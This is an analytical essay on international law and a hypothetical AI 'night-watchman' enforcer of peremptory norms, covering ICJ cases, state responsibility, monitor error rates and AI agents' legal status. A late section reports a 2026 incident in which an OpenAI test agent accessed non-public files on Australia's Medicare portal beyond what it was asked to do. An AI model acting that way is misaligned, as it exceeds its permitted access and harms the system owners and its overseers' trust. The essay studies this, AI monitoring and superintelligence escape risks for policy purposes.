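Someone has to decide whether a treaty really does conflict with a peremptory norm. At the Vienna conference of 1968 and 1969, governments worried that states would declare inconvenient treaties void on their own authority. France objected that the draft gave no court control over "such a new and imprecise notion". The Commission's answer, for treaties and other rules alike, is the recommended procedure in Conclusion 21:

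1. The state that considers a rule void notifies the other states concerned in writing and says what it proposes to do about it.
2. It waits at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If nobody objects, it may go ahead.
3. If a state concerned objects, they look for a settlement through negotiation, mediation, arbitration or another peaceful method listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter.
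4. If twelve months pass without a solution and the objecting state offers to take the dispute to the ICJ, or to another body that can give a binding decision, the first state should hold off until there is a ruling. If no such offer comes, the procedure no longer stands in its way.

The text uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall", because the Commission could not impose on all states a court procedure that some had accepted only by treaty. The Vienna Convention's version is stronger. It lets either party take such a dispute to the ICJ unless both choose arbitration, but some states joined with reservations to that part.

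The procedure is slow. If a state objects on the last day of the three months, a court case could start as late as fifteen months after the first notice. Germany's case against Italy, discussed below, took the ICJ a little over three years, so a contested claim could easily take more than four years to settle.

That delay is tolerable for a treaty on bases or borders, but it would make the procedure useless against an engineered virus, and the exception for special urgency shortens only the three-month wait. Most of the delay comes from the people and governments involved, so a faster institution could go through the same steps in hours. It should keep the rule that a state alleging a conflict cannot decide the allegation itself if its opponent is willing to go to court. An enforcer that identified a forbidden project, judged it and destroyed it would do what the procedure is meant to prevent.

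### Two cases that peremptory status did not win

Some lawyers have hoped that peremptory norms could do much more than invalidate treaties. Tladi's *The International Law Commission's Draft Conclusions on Peremptory Norms* describes hopes that they could remove all immunities and give international courts jurisdiction over states that never consented to it. The ICJ rejected both ideas. Tladi, who led the Commission's work on the subject, notes that even the less disputed effects are close to revolutionary for a system built on consent, since they end obligations that states freely accepted.

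The Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) sued Rwanda at the ICJ in May 2002, alleging genocide and other abuses on Congolese territory. The ICJ can hear a case between two states only if both have consented, either for that case or in advance. A clause in the Genocide Convention gives this consent in advance, but Rwanda had joined with a reservation excluding it. The DRC argued that the reservation was invalid because it stopped the Court from safeguarding peremptory norms.

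In *Armed Activities* (2006), the International Court of Justice agreed that the ban on genocide is peremptory, but held that this could not by itself give it jurisdiction, which always depends on consent. A state's duty to obey a rule is separate from a particular court's power to judge whether it has obeyed. Rwanda's reservation ruled out one way of settling disputes but left its duty not to commit genocide unchanged. So the DRC could not use the Convention to make Rwanda answer in that court for breaking a rule that Rwanda was undoubtedly bound to obey.

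The other case began with crimes of the Second World War. In 1944 German soldiers killed almost everyone in the Greek village of Distomo, according to *Hess on Italy v Germany* (2012), a commentary on the ruling. In 2000 Greece's highest civil court ordered Germany to pay compensation. Germany had invoked state immunity, the rule that one country's courts generally may not try another country. The court rejected this defence, partly because the compensation claims concerned breaches of peremptory norms. Italian courts later declared Greek judgments of this kind enforceable in Italy and allowed people to sue Germany there over wartime crimes. Germany took Italy to the ICJ in December 2008.

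In *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), Italy argued before the International Court of Justice that peremptory norms prevail over any inconsistent rule and therefore overrode state immunity. The court did not dispute that peremptory norms rank higher, but it found no conflict between them and immunity. The ban on killing civilians governs what soldiers may do, whereas immunity governs which courts may hear a claim about the killing. A court that grants immunity does not declare the killing lawful or help maintain an unlawful situation.

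The Court also gave a practical reason when it answered Italy's argument that the crimes were too grave for immunity. Immunity protects a state from the trial as well as the verdict, so a judge has to settle it before the trial starts. If a state lost immunity only when it had committed the crime, the judge would have to try the case to find out whether a trial was allowed. If an accusation were enough, any claimant could defeat immunity by wording the claim skilfully. Italy's last argument was that the victims had no other way to get compensation, but the Court held that immunity does not depend on whether they have one.

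Three judges dissented. The International Crimes Database notes that the ruling leaves courts free to hold individuals criminally responsible, but that was little help to families seeking compensation from the German state. The Court's reasoning seems logically sound to me, and I don't think the definition of a peremptory norm requires a different result. But the ruling means that someone can have a right of the highest rank and no court that will hear the claim.

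The disagreement behind such cases is partly about what the norms are for. In *Peremptory Norms and Fundamental Values*, Haque (2022) argues that peremptory norms exist to protect the fundamental values of the international community, and that the ban on derogation follows from that purpose. He rejects the view that the ban is their central feature. On that view, the ICJ's results look natural, because neither a court's lack of jurisdiction nor a grant of immunity gives anyone permission to kill. Haque's view makes it easier to ask why a norm meant to protect people should not also give them a remedy. The Commission left immunity out of its text on the ground that the question concerns particular norms, not peremptory norms in general.

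No court gains jurisdiction over a state merely because the rule it broke was peremptory, although what other states may do after a breach is a separate matter. Under the night-watchman proposal, by contrast, the enforcer would have the power to physically prevent the prohibited act, and no court would be involved.

### When nobody can break the rule

Legal scholars debated physical prevention well before anyone proposed a superintelligent enforcer. Edward Cheng's *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior* (2006) contrasts laws that threaten punishment with laws that change people's surroundings to make a rule harder to break. Christina Mulligan's *Perfect Enforcement of Law* (2008) discusses when governments should use technology to enforce rules completely and when they should limit it. Michael Rich's *Should We Make Crime Impossible?* (2013) discusses cars that will not start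 for a drunk driver.

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) applies the idea of perfect enforcement to AI agents. Officials today have limited time and attention, so they detect only some breaches of the law. AI agents working at superhuman speed and scale could find and penalise even the most minor ones. Kolt thinks this would probably change our relationship with law for the worse. Some of the losses would be greater with the night watchman, because it would stop people from breaking the rule instead of punishing them afterwards.

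Physical prevention removes the chance to break a rule and offer an excuse afterwards. A car that will not start for a drunk driver will not start even when he is the only person who can take a bleeding neighbour to hospital. If he drove an ordinary car, a court could hear his reasons later and acquit him. This loss is small for the old peremptory norms, because Conclusion 18 has already removed the excuses and few people would want them back. It is larger for the newer prohibitions on an enforcer's list. For example, a government might want to train a forbidden AI system because it saw no other way to stop a pandemic. Under an ordinary treaty it could train the system and then plead necessity, perhaps successfully, but the enforcer would prevent the training.

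People would also lose the trial that normally comes before a sanction. Kolt warns that people who want to challenge a law might be penalized before a court hears them. With prevention, a court may not even have an act to examine. If the enforcer wrecks a laboratory because it predicts that the staff will release a virus, neither the staff nor the enforcer can prove what the staff would have done, because the result is a wrecked laboratory and no pandemic whether or not the prediction was right.

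Physical prevention would also make bad rules harder to correct. Kolt worries about losing civil disobedience against unjust laws, and states too sometimes change a rule by breaking it. This is a weak objection to physically enforcing a ban on genocide, since nobody needs the freedom to break it. The objection is much stronger for the night watchman's vaguer duties, such as preventing underhanded negotiation, and is another reason to drop them.

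Physical prevention would also make it harder to tell whether people accept the rule. Kolt draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that people in a working legal system use its rules as standards for judging their own and others' conduct, not just to predict punishment. Peremptory norms depend heavily on this attitude because the threat of punishment is so unreliable. If an enforcer made invasion impossible for a century, nobody would know which governments had come to reject invasion and which were only waiting for the enforcer to fail.

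The main reply is that some harms cannot be punished afterwards. Punishment can deter only people who expect to be alive and within reach, and compensation requires survivors. A sect that wants to end humanity does not fear a trial, and a superintelligence that escapes human control may leave no court to hold one. Even for lesser harms, legal remedies after the fact have a poor record. Sixty-eight years after the Distomo massacre, the ICJ was still deciding where victims of wartime atrocities could sue. The reply seems right for engineered pandemics and uncontrolled superintelligence, and it justifies some form of prevention. But it applies only to harms that really are final, and it assumes that the enforcer can tell which projects would cause them.

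### Ten forbidden projects in ten million

A calculation with invented numbers for a hypothetical monitor is the easiest way to show how hard it is to tell them apart.

Suppose that an enforcer watches ten million projects, such as biology laboratories and large computing jobs, and that ten of them are forbidden. Its monitor catches 99% of the forbidden projects and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. The monitor therefore flags 9.9 forbidden projects on average, and about 10,000 lawful ones:

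- correct flags: 10 × 0.99 = 9.9
- false flags: 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000
- share of flags that are right: 9.9 ÷ (9.9 + 10,000) ≈ 0.001

Only about one in a thousand of the monitor's flags is correct, although the monitor is very accurate by ordinary standards. Lawful projects outnumber forbidden ones by almost a million to one, so a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. For at least half of its flags to be correct, a single check could wrongly flag at most about one lawful project in a million.

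An enforcer that destroyed every flagged project would thus destroy about a thousand lawful ones for each forbidden one. If each mistaken strike killed ten people, about 100,000 innocent people would die. The strikes would still save lives overall if each forbidden project would otherwise have killed more than about 10,100 people, and an engineered pandemic could easily kill more than that. A system designed only to minimise expected deaths could therefore bomb ten thousand lawful laboratories without malfunctioning.

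A first flag should trigger only a reversible response. The enforcer could cut a laboratory's power or freeze a training run for two days while inspectors investigated. Ten thousand short pauses would be a serious nuisance, and some would ruin experiments, but the people affected could be compensated. A pause would prevent nearly as much harm as a strike if it came before the virus was released or the AI system escaped.

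Further checks can then improve the odds before anyone does something permanent. The table assumes that each later check, like the first, keeps 99% of the forbidden projects that reach it. In the second and third rows, each later check wrongly keeps only 0.1% of the lawful ones, and its mistakes are independent of those made by earlier checks.

| Checks before acting | Forbidden projects still flagged | Lawful projects still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
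|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9.9 | about 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Two, with independent errors | 9.8 | about 10 | 49% |
| Three, with independent errors | 9.7 | about 0.01 | 99.9% |
| Three, where each later check clears only 90% of false flags | 9.7 | about 100 | 9% |

With three independent checks, nearly every remaining flag is correct, but the enforcer misses more forbidden projects. The expected number that escape rises from 0.1 to 0.3. If one of them could end civilisation, the added accuracy doesn't justify the added risk when the enforcer is deciding whom to pause, though it may when the enforcer is deciding what to destroy.

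The assumption most likely to fail is that the checks are independent. A vaccine laboratory that works with dangerous viruses may look like a weapons laboratory on every check, because the two have similar equipment and order similar materials. If each later check clears only 90% of the false flags that reach it, as in the last row, about a hundred lawful projects are still flagged after all three checks, and about ten out of eleven remaining flags are wrong. A second AI system trained on the same data as the first would probably share many of its mistakes. A human inspector who walks into the building and opens the freezers is slower, but much more likely to notice something the other checks missed.

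If the monitor reassessed all ten million projects every month, with new errors each time, it would produce about 120,000 false flags a year. People running forbidden projects would also learn what the monitor looks for and disguise their projects as lawful ones, which would lower the 99% detection rate. Invasions are easier to monitor because there are few armies and they are hard to hide. An enforcer could therefore reasonably act on a single warning about a tank column, but should not act on a single warning about a freezer of viruses.

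Nobody would know the enforcer's error rates at the start, and whether anyone ever learned them would depend on how it intervened. If it paused the flagged activity, inspectors could check whether the flag was right and count the mistakes. A strike would destroy much of the evidence, so an enforcer that always struck first could be wrong a thousand times for every time it was right without anyone being able to show it.

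## Who is bound: states, private persons and AI agents

Most of the laboratories and computing jobs that such a monitor would watch belong to companies, universities and private people, but peremptory norms, as the International Law Commission describes them, bind states. International law usually reaches everyone else by holding a government responsible for what they do. It has barely begun to deal with AI agents, meaning AI systems that pursue goals by taking actions with little or no human direction at each step.

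### When a private act becomes the state's

A state has broken international law only if the act in question was its own and violated one of its obligations. Attribution is the legal step that makes an act the state's own. The Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which are not a treaty but which courts mostly treat as custom. Under these articles, a state answers for:

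- its organs, such as the army, the police and ministries (Article 4);
- private bodies that exercise governmental powers given to them by law, such as a company that runs a prison (Article 5);
- private people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8);
- private acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own (Article 11).

Under Article 7, a state is also responsible when its organs, or bodies it has empowered, exceed their authority or disobey orders, so a government cannot escape responsibility for a massacre by proving that it told the soldiers not to shoot.

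Proving that private people acted for a state is much harder. In November 1979, militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage. The ICJ held in 1980 that the seizure was not at first Iran's act, because there was too little evidence that the militants were acting for the state. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed it and the authorities decided to continue it.

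The Court was stricter still in 1986, when it decided Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had financed, trained and armed. It held the United States responsible for its own part in the war but not for the contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not shown that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which the contras committed them. In 1999 the Yugoslavia tribunal proposed a looser test for organised armed groups, which required only overall control of the group. In 2007 the ICJ declined to use that test for state responsibility.

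A government is not responsible for everything an AI company's agents do just because it funds the company, buys its models and shares intelligence with it. It would probably have to direct or control the particular operation. This was hard to prove even with human rebels, whose commanders and radio traffic could provide evidence. If someone gives an AI agent a broad goal and the agent chooses the method, there may be no order for the particular operation.

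### Answering for a failure to prevent

The ICJ also held Iran responsible for failing to protect the embassy while the militants were attacking it. This finding did not require attributing the attack to Iran, because a state can break the law by letting others do harm.

The classic case is *Corfu Channel* (1949). Mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946 and killed more than forty sailors. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the Court concluded that Albania must have known about them and should have warned the ships. It held that no state may knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states.

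The *Trail Smelter* arbitration is closer to the regulation of technology. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged land across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the tribunal held Canada responsible for the smelter's conduct and set detailed rules for controlling its emissions. Only the United States and Canada were parties, so Canada had to deal with the company.

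A state's duty to prevent genocide extends beyond its own territory. Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. In 2007 the ICJ found that the killings were not attributable to Serbia, but that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide because it had influence over the killers, had reason to know of the danger and did nothing. Bosnia received no compensation because it had not shown that Serbian pressure would have stopped the massacre.

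The duty to prevent is a duty to make an effort, which lawyers call due diligence. How much a state must do depends on what it knew or should have known, and on what it was able to do. This standard is fair to governments, but it leaves a large gap in protection against dangerous technology. A poor country with no biosafety inspectors could satisfy the duty while a sect made a virus on its territory. A night watchman would have to act then, even though the host government had done nothing wrong.

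### People can stand trial, companies mostly cannot

International criminal law applies directly to individuals. The Nuremberg tribunal explained in 1946 that "crimes against international law are committed by men, not by abstract entities", and that the law could be enforced only by punishing the people who commit them. The International Criminal Court (ICC) now tries people for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression.

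These four crimes would cover only some of the acts on a night watchman's list of prohibitions. Under the ICC's statute, only people in a position to control or direct a state's political or military action can commit aggression, so a private warlord cannot. Crimes against humanity require an attack on civilians that follows the policy of a state or an organisation. A lone bioterrorist in peacetime may therefore fall outside all four crimes, even if he kills many people, and prosecutors would have to rely on national law. Training a superintelligence is not an international crime.

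Article 25 of the statute limits the ICC to "natural persons", meaning human beings, so it can try a chief executive but not the firm. France proposed adding companies at the 1998 conference that drafted the statute, but states did not agree, partly because many national systems had no criminal liability for companies. To convict an executive, a prosecutor has to show that he or she had the required intent and knowledge, which is difficult in a large organisation where each person knew only part of what was happening.

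Victims can sometimes sue the company instead, depending on the country. In *Nevsun v. Araya* (2020), three Eritreans sued Nevsun, a Canadian mining company, in British Columbia. They said that Eritrea had conscripted them and forced them to work at a mine in which Nevsun indirectly held a 60% stake. They alleged slavery, forced labour and crimes against humanity. Nevsun denied the allegations and asked the courts to dismiss the case.

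Canada's Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to dismiss the case against Nevsun. Canadian judges treat customary international law as part of their own common law, and the majority held that it was not "plain and obvious" that companies are exempt from it. That test was easy to meet because the Court was deciding only whether the case could go to trial. Two of the dissenting judges thought that a ban on slavery doesn't by itself give anyone a right to sue a company for damages, and that legislators should decide whether to create one. The parties settled later that year, so no court decided whether Nevsun had broken international law.

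Two years earlier, the US Supreme Court had ruled the opposite way in *Jesner v. Arab Bank*, also by five votes to four. It held that nobody can sue a foreign company under the Alien Tort Statute, the old law that human rights lawyers had used for such claims. A mining company or an AI company can therefore face a claim in Vancouver that it would not face in New York, although the ban on slavery is the same in both places.

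### Resolution 1540

The closest precedent for policing private access to a technology is UN Security Council Resolution 1540. In early 2004 the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to other countries through a network that relied on private businessmen and workshops. The existing treaties on weapons of mass destruction mostly restrained governments. On 28 April 2004 the Council used its power to bind all UN members and unanimously required every state to help restrain private actors as well.

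States have three main duties under the resolution. They must not help non-state actors, meaning people or bodies that act without a state's lawful authority, to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing or using such weapons. They must also control related materials through measures such as accounting, physical protection, border checks and export licences.

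In Resolution 1540, the Security Council imposed obligations only on states. A terrorist who buys a pathogen breaks the criminal law that the resolution obliged his country to pass, but not the resolution itself. Ordinary police and courts handle the arrest and trial, and the ban's effectiveness depends on each country's law.

Compliance has improved slowly. The Council gave states six months to report on what they had done, and most missed the deadline. By 2008, 155 states had submitted a first report, and by 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had. Passing laws has taken longer. The Council's committee counted 65 states with legislation against the spread of these weapons in 2006 and about 140 in 2011, so about fifty still lacked such laws seven years after the Council made them compulsory. The committee's reviews have found weaker controls on biological materials than on nuclear and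 chemical ones. It cannot punish states that fall behind, and many of those states lack money and trained staff more than willingness.

Fifty gaps are a serious problem for preventing bioterrorism, since a terrorist needs only one country with weak controls. They would matter less for training a superintelligence, as long as that requires enormous data centres, because the few governments that host them could address most of the danger. A 1540-style resolution on large training runs might therefore work better than the original. It would work much less well for trained AI agents, which people can copy and run on rented servers almost anywhere.

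### Agents without legal personality

A legal person is anyone or anything that can hold legal rights and duties. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI agents are not. In *From Slaves to Synths*, Chesterman (2026) argues that most legal systems could give AI agents legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now.

He separates two reasons for creating a legal person. One is practical: companies, for example, are legal persons so that they can own property, sign contracts and pay damages. The other is moral, because some beings deserve to have rights. He thinks neither reason is strong enough at present to justify legal personality for AI. Granting it would be easy enough, since legislators and courts have already recognised temples in India and a river in New Zealand as persons. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most advanced robots might become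 "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause.

Chesterman's main objection to making AI systems legal persons is that people could use them to avoid liability. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim damages from the car, which owns nothing. Companies pose a similar risk, but they are groups of humans, and courts can sometimes hold the people in charge liable. He would prefer traceable code, strict duties of oversight, and compulsory financial security for possible harm. He notes that the law already treats a bad trade by an algorithm as its user's error.

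The pen comparison gets weaker as the agent makes more of the decisions. Kolt describes a founder who gives a team of AI agents initial instructions and then lets them run a start-up without oversight. One agent may breach a website's terms of service while collecting data, and another may put fraudulent forecasts in a pitch to investors. The agents have no legal personality, and it may be difficult to hold the founder liable for things he neither ordered nor knew about. Kolt nevertheless calls the agents de facto subjects of law, because their conduct can comply with the law or violate it.

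Legislators can apply that idea without creating a new kind of legal person. Kolt notes that frontier AI statutes in California and New York refer to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. An enforcer's mandate could use the same formula, defining the forbidden act by what happens, whoever or whatever does it, without first having to settle whether a machine can have intentions.

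That works for most items on a night watchman's list but not for genocide, which depends on intent. If an AI agent sent to "pacify" a province began killing one ethnic group, a court would need to find the intent in some human, but an enforcer that only had to stop the killing would not need to establish intent.

### Agents built to obey a treaty

The usual approach is to make people liable for what their agents do. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes also building the rule into the agent. A treaty-following agent would carry out the instructions of its principal (whoever it works for) but refuse any that would violate a designated treaty. States could negotiate a treaty for this purpose and commit to deploying only agents that follow it.

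Building AI agents that refuse to break a treaty is meant to solve some familiar problems with arms control. Each party worries that the other will cheat, but thorough checks would expose military and commercial secrets. The parties may also doubt that a country that leads in AI will keep its promise to share the benefits later. If agents do much of a government's work, their refusal to break the treaty helps keep the government to its word. Inspection is still necessary, but the other party now has to verify that the agents really are built this way and that no unrestricted ones are working elsewhere.

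When the agent misreads the treaty, finds a loophole or malfunctions, the proposal is that its acts should count as acts of the state that deployed it. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that such agents could be technically and politically useful even if their legal status stayed unclear, but that the arrangement would be stronger if states settled the question. The paper rejects legal personality for the agents as unnecessary and possibly counterproductive. It favours an "evolutive" reading of the 2001 articles, which interprets their terms in the light of later developments.

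The 2001 articles were written about people, so they have to be stretched to cover AI agents. Article 8 covers a "person or group of persons" acting under a state's direction or control, and an AI agent is not a person. Lawyers could call the agent a tool and attribute its acts to the state through the official who used it, but that argument is strained when the agent does something the official never wanted. Article 7 is a better analogy. A state is responsible for a soldier who disobeys orders because it chose to give him a gun and a uniform, and the same could be said of a government that gives an AI agent access to its networks. Without such a rule, a state could benefit from autonomous agents and deny responsibility whenever they were caught.

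The proposal covers only agents that states deploy and leaves aside the "admittedly critical question" of agents deployed by private actors. That limit is reasonable for a paper, but private companies build the most capable agents today, and the threats in the night-watchman proposal include terrorists who would never choose a treaty-following model. An agent that refuses to break a treaty also does nothing to stop other agents from breaking it.

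### An AI agent on an Australian government portal

A case from 2026 shows how these rules apply to private agents. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government emails and text messages. OpenAI was testing the agent internally, without the safeguards its public models usually have, and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent turned to the Medicare portal after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency.

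The harm was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI says its review found no sign of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the incident "relatively minor", though he and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also called it unacceptable. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

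OpenAI noticed the access in August, during a review of its agents' past behaviour. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 83 days after the event, by emailing an address meant for tips from the public. Staff found the message the next day and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney in October and apologised to a parliamentary inquiry. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email.

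No list of peremptory norms includes a ban on reading someone else's statistics, so nobody broke one. Even if an American intelligence agency had read them, lawyers would disagree about whether the agency had broken international law. France has said that a state's intrusion into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty, while the United Kingdom has said that no specific rule of that kind exists for cyber activity.

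The United States is almost certainly not responsible for the agent's conduct. OpenAI is not an organ of the US government, it was running its own test, and nothing public suggests that the government directed the test or later adopted the result as its own. The duty to prevent harm also gives Australia only a weak claim, because the damage was slight and the US government could hardly have been expected to know in June what OpenAI itself did not discover until August.

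That second argument will not work forever, because OpenAI has since informed more than 100 organisations around the world of incidents involving its agents. If a similar agent did serious damage to a foreign hospital next year, the US government could not plausibly claim that the danger was unforeseeable, and the affected country could ask what the government had done about it. This would be a new and contestable application of *Corfu Channel*, but it would not need a new treaty.

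That leaves Australian law, which has an offence of unauthorised access to restricted data. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, called AI agents "a poor fit" for it. The agent has no legal personality, so it cannot have intent or knowledge in the legal sense. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or someone who works there had the required state of mind, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw.

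Australia's federal criminal code allows a court to find a company's fault in a corporate culture that tolerated lawbreaking. But the code attributes a physical act to a company when an employee, officer or agent of the company commits it. "Agent" here presumably means someone with legal authority to act for the company, which software lacks. A prosecutor could reply that the people at OpenAI who started the test committed the act through the software. No court has ruled on either argument in this case. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wanted Australia to prosecute the company anyway, arguing that it could easily have prevented the intrusion by disconnecting the computer from the internet.

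A prosecution looks unlikely. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of a news report, the Australian Federal Police told parliament that it had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The report also says the agent broke no current law, which may be right but is a journalist's conclusion. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* quotes Marles as saying in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law. When a reporter asked Albanese in November whether OpenAI had escaped charges on a technicality, he did not answer directly.

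Australia can still protest to the United States, and it has complained to OpenAI's chief executive. It cannot lawfully take countermeasures against the United States without showing that the United States committed a breach. Countermeasures are otherwise unlawful acts, short of force, meant to make another state stop a breach. Australia could also make access to its market conditional on how companies build and supervise their agents, an option *Treaty-Following AI* also suggests for middle powers. And it can change its own law, as it now plans to do.

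On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the incident. It plans a regulator with power to impose significant penalties and to punish companies that do not promptly report incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review also suggested a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that did not take reasonable steps to prevent its model's harmful conduct. Reporting is voluntary for now, as OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged, and both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

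The proposed offence would treat companies roughly as the ICJ treated Serbia. A court would ask what the company knew, what it could have done and whether it tried. It would not need to attribute the agent's act to the company or look for intent inside a machine. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Such an offence seems to be the best available way to deal with private agents, because it puts pressure on the people who can change how the agents behave. Its weakness, which the duty on states shares, is that a company that took every reasonable step would not be liable even though the harm had happened.

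### Dealing with people directly

An enforcer with jurisdiction over private people and AI agents could act without any of these steps. It would not have to prove who controlled the agent or wait for the host country to pass a law. To stop a virus from leaving a building, for example, it would need to know where the building is and what is inside. This matters most in countries that cannot police a dangerous project and for agents with no identifiable operator, such as copies still running after the person who started them has lost track of them.

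International law already allows something similar for pirates. Any state may seize a pirate ship on the high seas, arrest the crew and try them in its own courts, whatever their nationality. But this power applies only outside every state's territory, whereas the night watchman would act inside countries. Arrested pirates also get a trial, which the proposal doesn't guarantee.

Direct jurisdiction also requires direct surveillance. The Medicare portal's operator did not notice the intrusion, and OpenAI took almost two months to find it in its own records. In October OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 specialised processors. At that rate, a year of searching one company's records for past incidents would cost over $180 million. An enforcer would have to search everywhere and detect incidents almost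 immediately. More capable AI should make this cheaper, but the enforcer would still be reading the working records of every large laboratory and AI company in the world, the great majority of which had done nothing wrong.

The incident would also be a bad reason to build such an enforcer. A few files of aggregate statistics fall far below the threshold of a mandate about invasions and pandemics, and an enforcer that stepped in would have become a global police force for computer crime. But the agent's first steps might look much the same whether it was heading for a spending table or for the controls of a power grid. An enforcer might be too late if it waited until the difference was obvious, but it would take over much of the work of national police if it never waited.

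The greatest loss for the people concerned would be the protection that governments now give them against foreign power. Someone wanted abroad can usually contest extradition before a judge at home, and many countries refuse to hand people over if they might be executed. The ICC may take a case only if no state with jurisdiction is genuinely willing and able to deal with it. A government can also take up its citizens' claims against another state, which lawyers call diplomatic protection. Mexico did this in 2003, when it sued the United States at the ICJ over about fifty Mexicans on death row. The police had not told most of them that they had a right to contact their consulate. The Court ruled for Mexico in 2004 and ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences.

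This protection is unreliable. Texas executed one of those men, José Medellín, in 2008 without the review that the Court had ordered. A government may decline to take up a claim, and stateless people have no government to ask. In Rwanda in 1994, the state was organising the killing of Tutsi, so an enforcer that bypassed the state would not have deprived them of any protection. The case for direct action is strongest when people need protection from their own government, as the Tutsi did.

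If a foreign power mistakenly shut down a scientist's laboratory in Nairobi today, Kenya could demand the evidence, send its own inspectors and claim compensation. If the shutdown came from an enforcer that no state can resist, Kenya could do only what the enforcer's mandate allowed. The mandate should therefore borrow the International Criminal Court's rule and leave enforcement to the host government unless that government is unwilling or unable to act in time. If even a few hours' delay would be dangerous, the enforcer could pause the work and notify Kenya immediately afterwards. Kenya would then have the right to inspect the laboratory and argue the scientist's case.

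A host government might abuse this by warning the suspects or stalling until they finish. That risk is a good reason to let the enforcer pause a suspected project before it tells anyone, but it doesn't justify keeping the government out once the pause is in place.

Shutting down an AI agent can affect people who have rights, such as patients in a hospital whose drug orders it is running, even though the agent has no government to lose and, on Chesterman's view, no legal rights of its own. The company that made the agent would also remain free to start another. The enforcer could keep stopping new agents, or it could give the evidence to a national court with the power to fine the company.

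## What is forbidden: known wrongs and technologies not yet built

An enforcer that could deal directly with companies, individuals and AI agents would still need a definition of what to stop them from doing. The drafters of its mandate could copy the definitions of genocide and slavery that courts have used for decades, but for engineered pandemics and rival superintelligences they would need definitions that apply before anyone gets hurt.

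### Wrongs that need no threshold

The norms in the Commission's annex identify wrongs by act and purpose, regardless of the tools used. The Nazis killed with gas and bullets and many of the killers in Rwanda used machetes, but both campaigns were genocide. A ban that defined genocide by its equipment would have had to cover machetes, which are common farm tools.

The International Law Commission only named the norms, and their definitions come mostly from treaties and courts. The Genocide Convention, for example, lists five acts that can amount to genocide, from killing members of a group to taking away its children. The ban on torture has a threshold, since the pain must be severe. But a judge applies that threshold afterwards to a particular victim, and nobody has to express it as a number.

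Judges can work with loose definitions like these because they rule on acts that have already happened. Mistakes in borderline cases also tend not to be serious. For example, if a court mislabels torture as "cruel treatment", the act is still illegal.

A ban on a dangerous technology has to stop laboratories that violate it before they harm anyone, without stopping those that use the same equipment for lawful work. Drafters can try to distinguish the two by the outcome they fear, the purpose of the people involved, or an ingredient that inspectors can measure.

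### Defining a ban by its outcome

Article II of the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, defines superintelligence by outcome, as any AI whose thinking is so far beyond human ability that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity".

A lawyer with experience at technology companies has criticised campaigns that define AGI this way, as whatever might lead to human extinction. Regulation has to take effect before the harm, but a rule triggered by extinction takes effect when nobody is left to enforce it. The word "could" in the draft agreement avoids the most literal version of this problem, since nobody has to wait for the destruction. But somebody still has to know what a system could do, and by the draft agreement's own account, nobody can confidently predict this before training the system.

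An enforcer that waited to test the finished system would act too late. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that once a developer has trained a dangerous model, other states may have no way to verify that every copy is gone. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A frontier model may need 10,000 or even 100,000 chips to train, but it can then run on a few.

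The same lawyer worries about companies that obey the letter of a vague rule but defeat its purpose, as multinationals do when they avoid tax legally. Ordinary law can tolerate vague boundaries because a court that confuses murder with manslaughter does a serious but limited wrong. A lawyer working in Tokyo replied that vagueness can help the regulator. In his account, Japan's tax authority keeps the legal limits ambiguous and penalises companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith, so companies stay further from those limits. That seems plausible for a professional agency that answers to courts and a parliament, but it would be a frightening way to run an enforcer that nobody can overrule.

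A superintelligent enforcer might be able to predict what an unfinished system would do, which would make an outcome-based ban usable for the first time. But human experts could not check the prediction, so the people the enforcer stopped would have to trust it.

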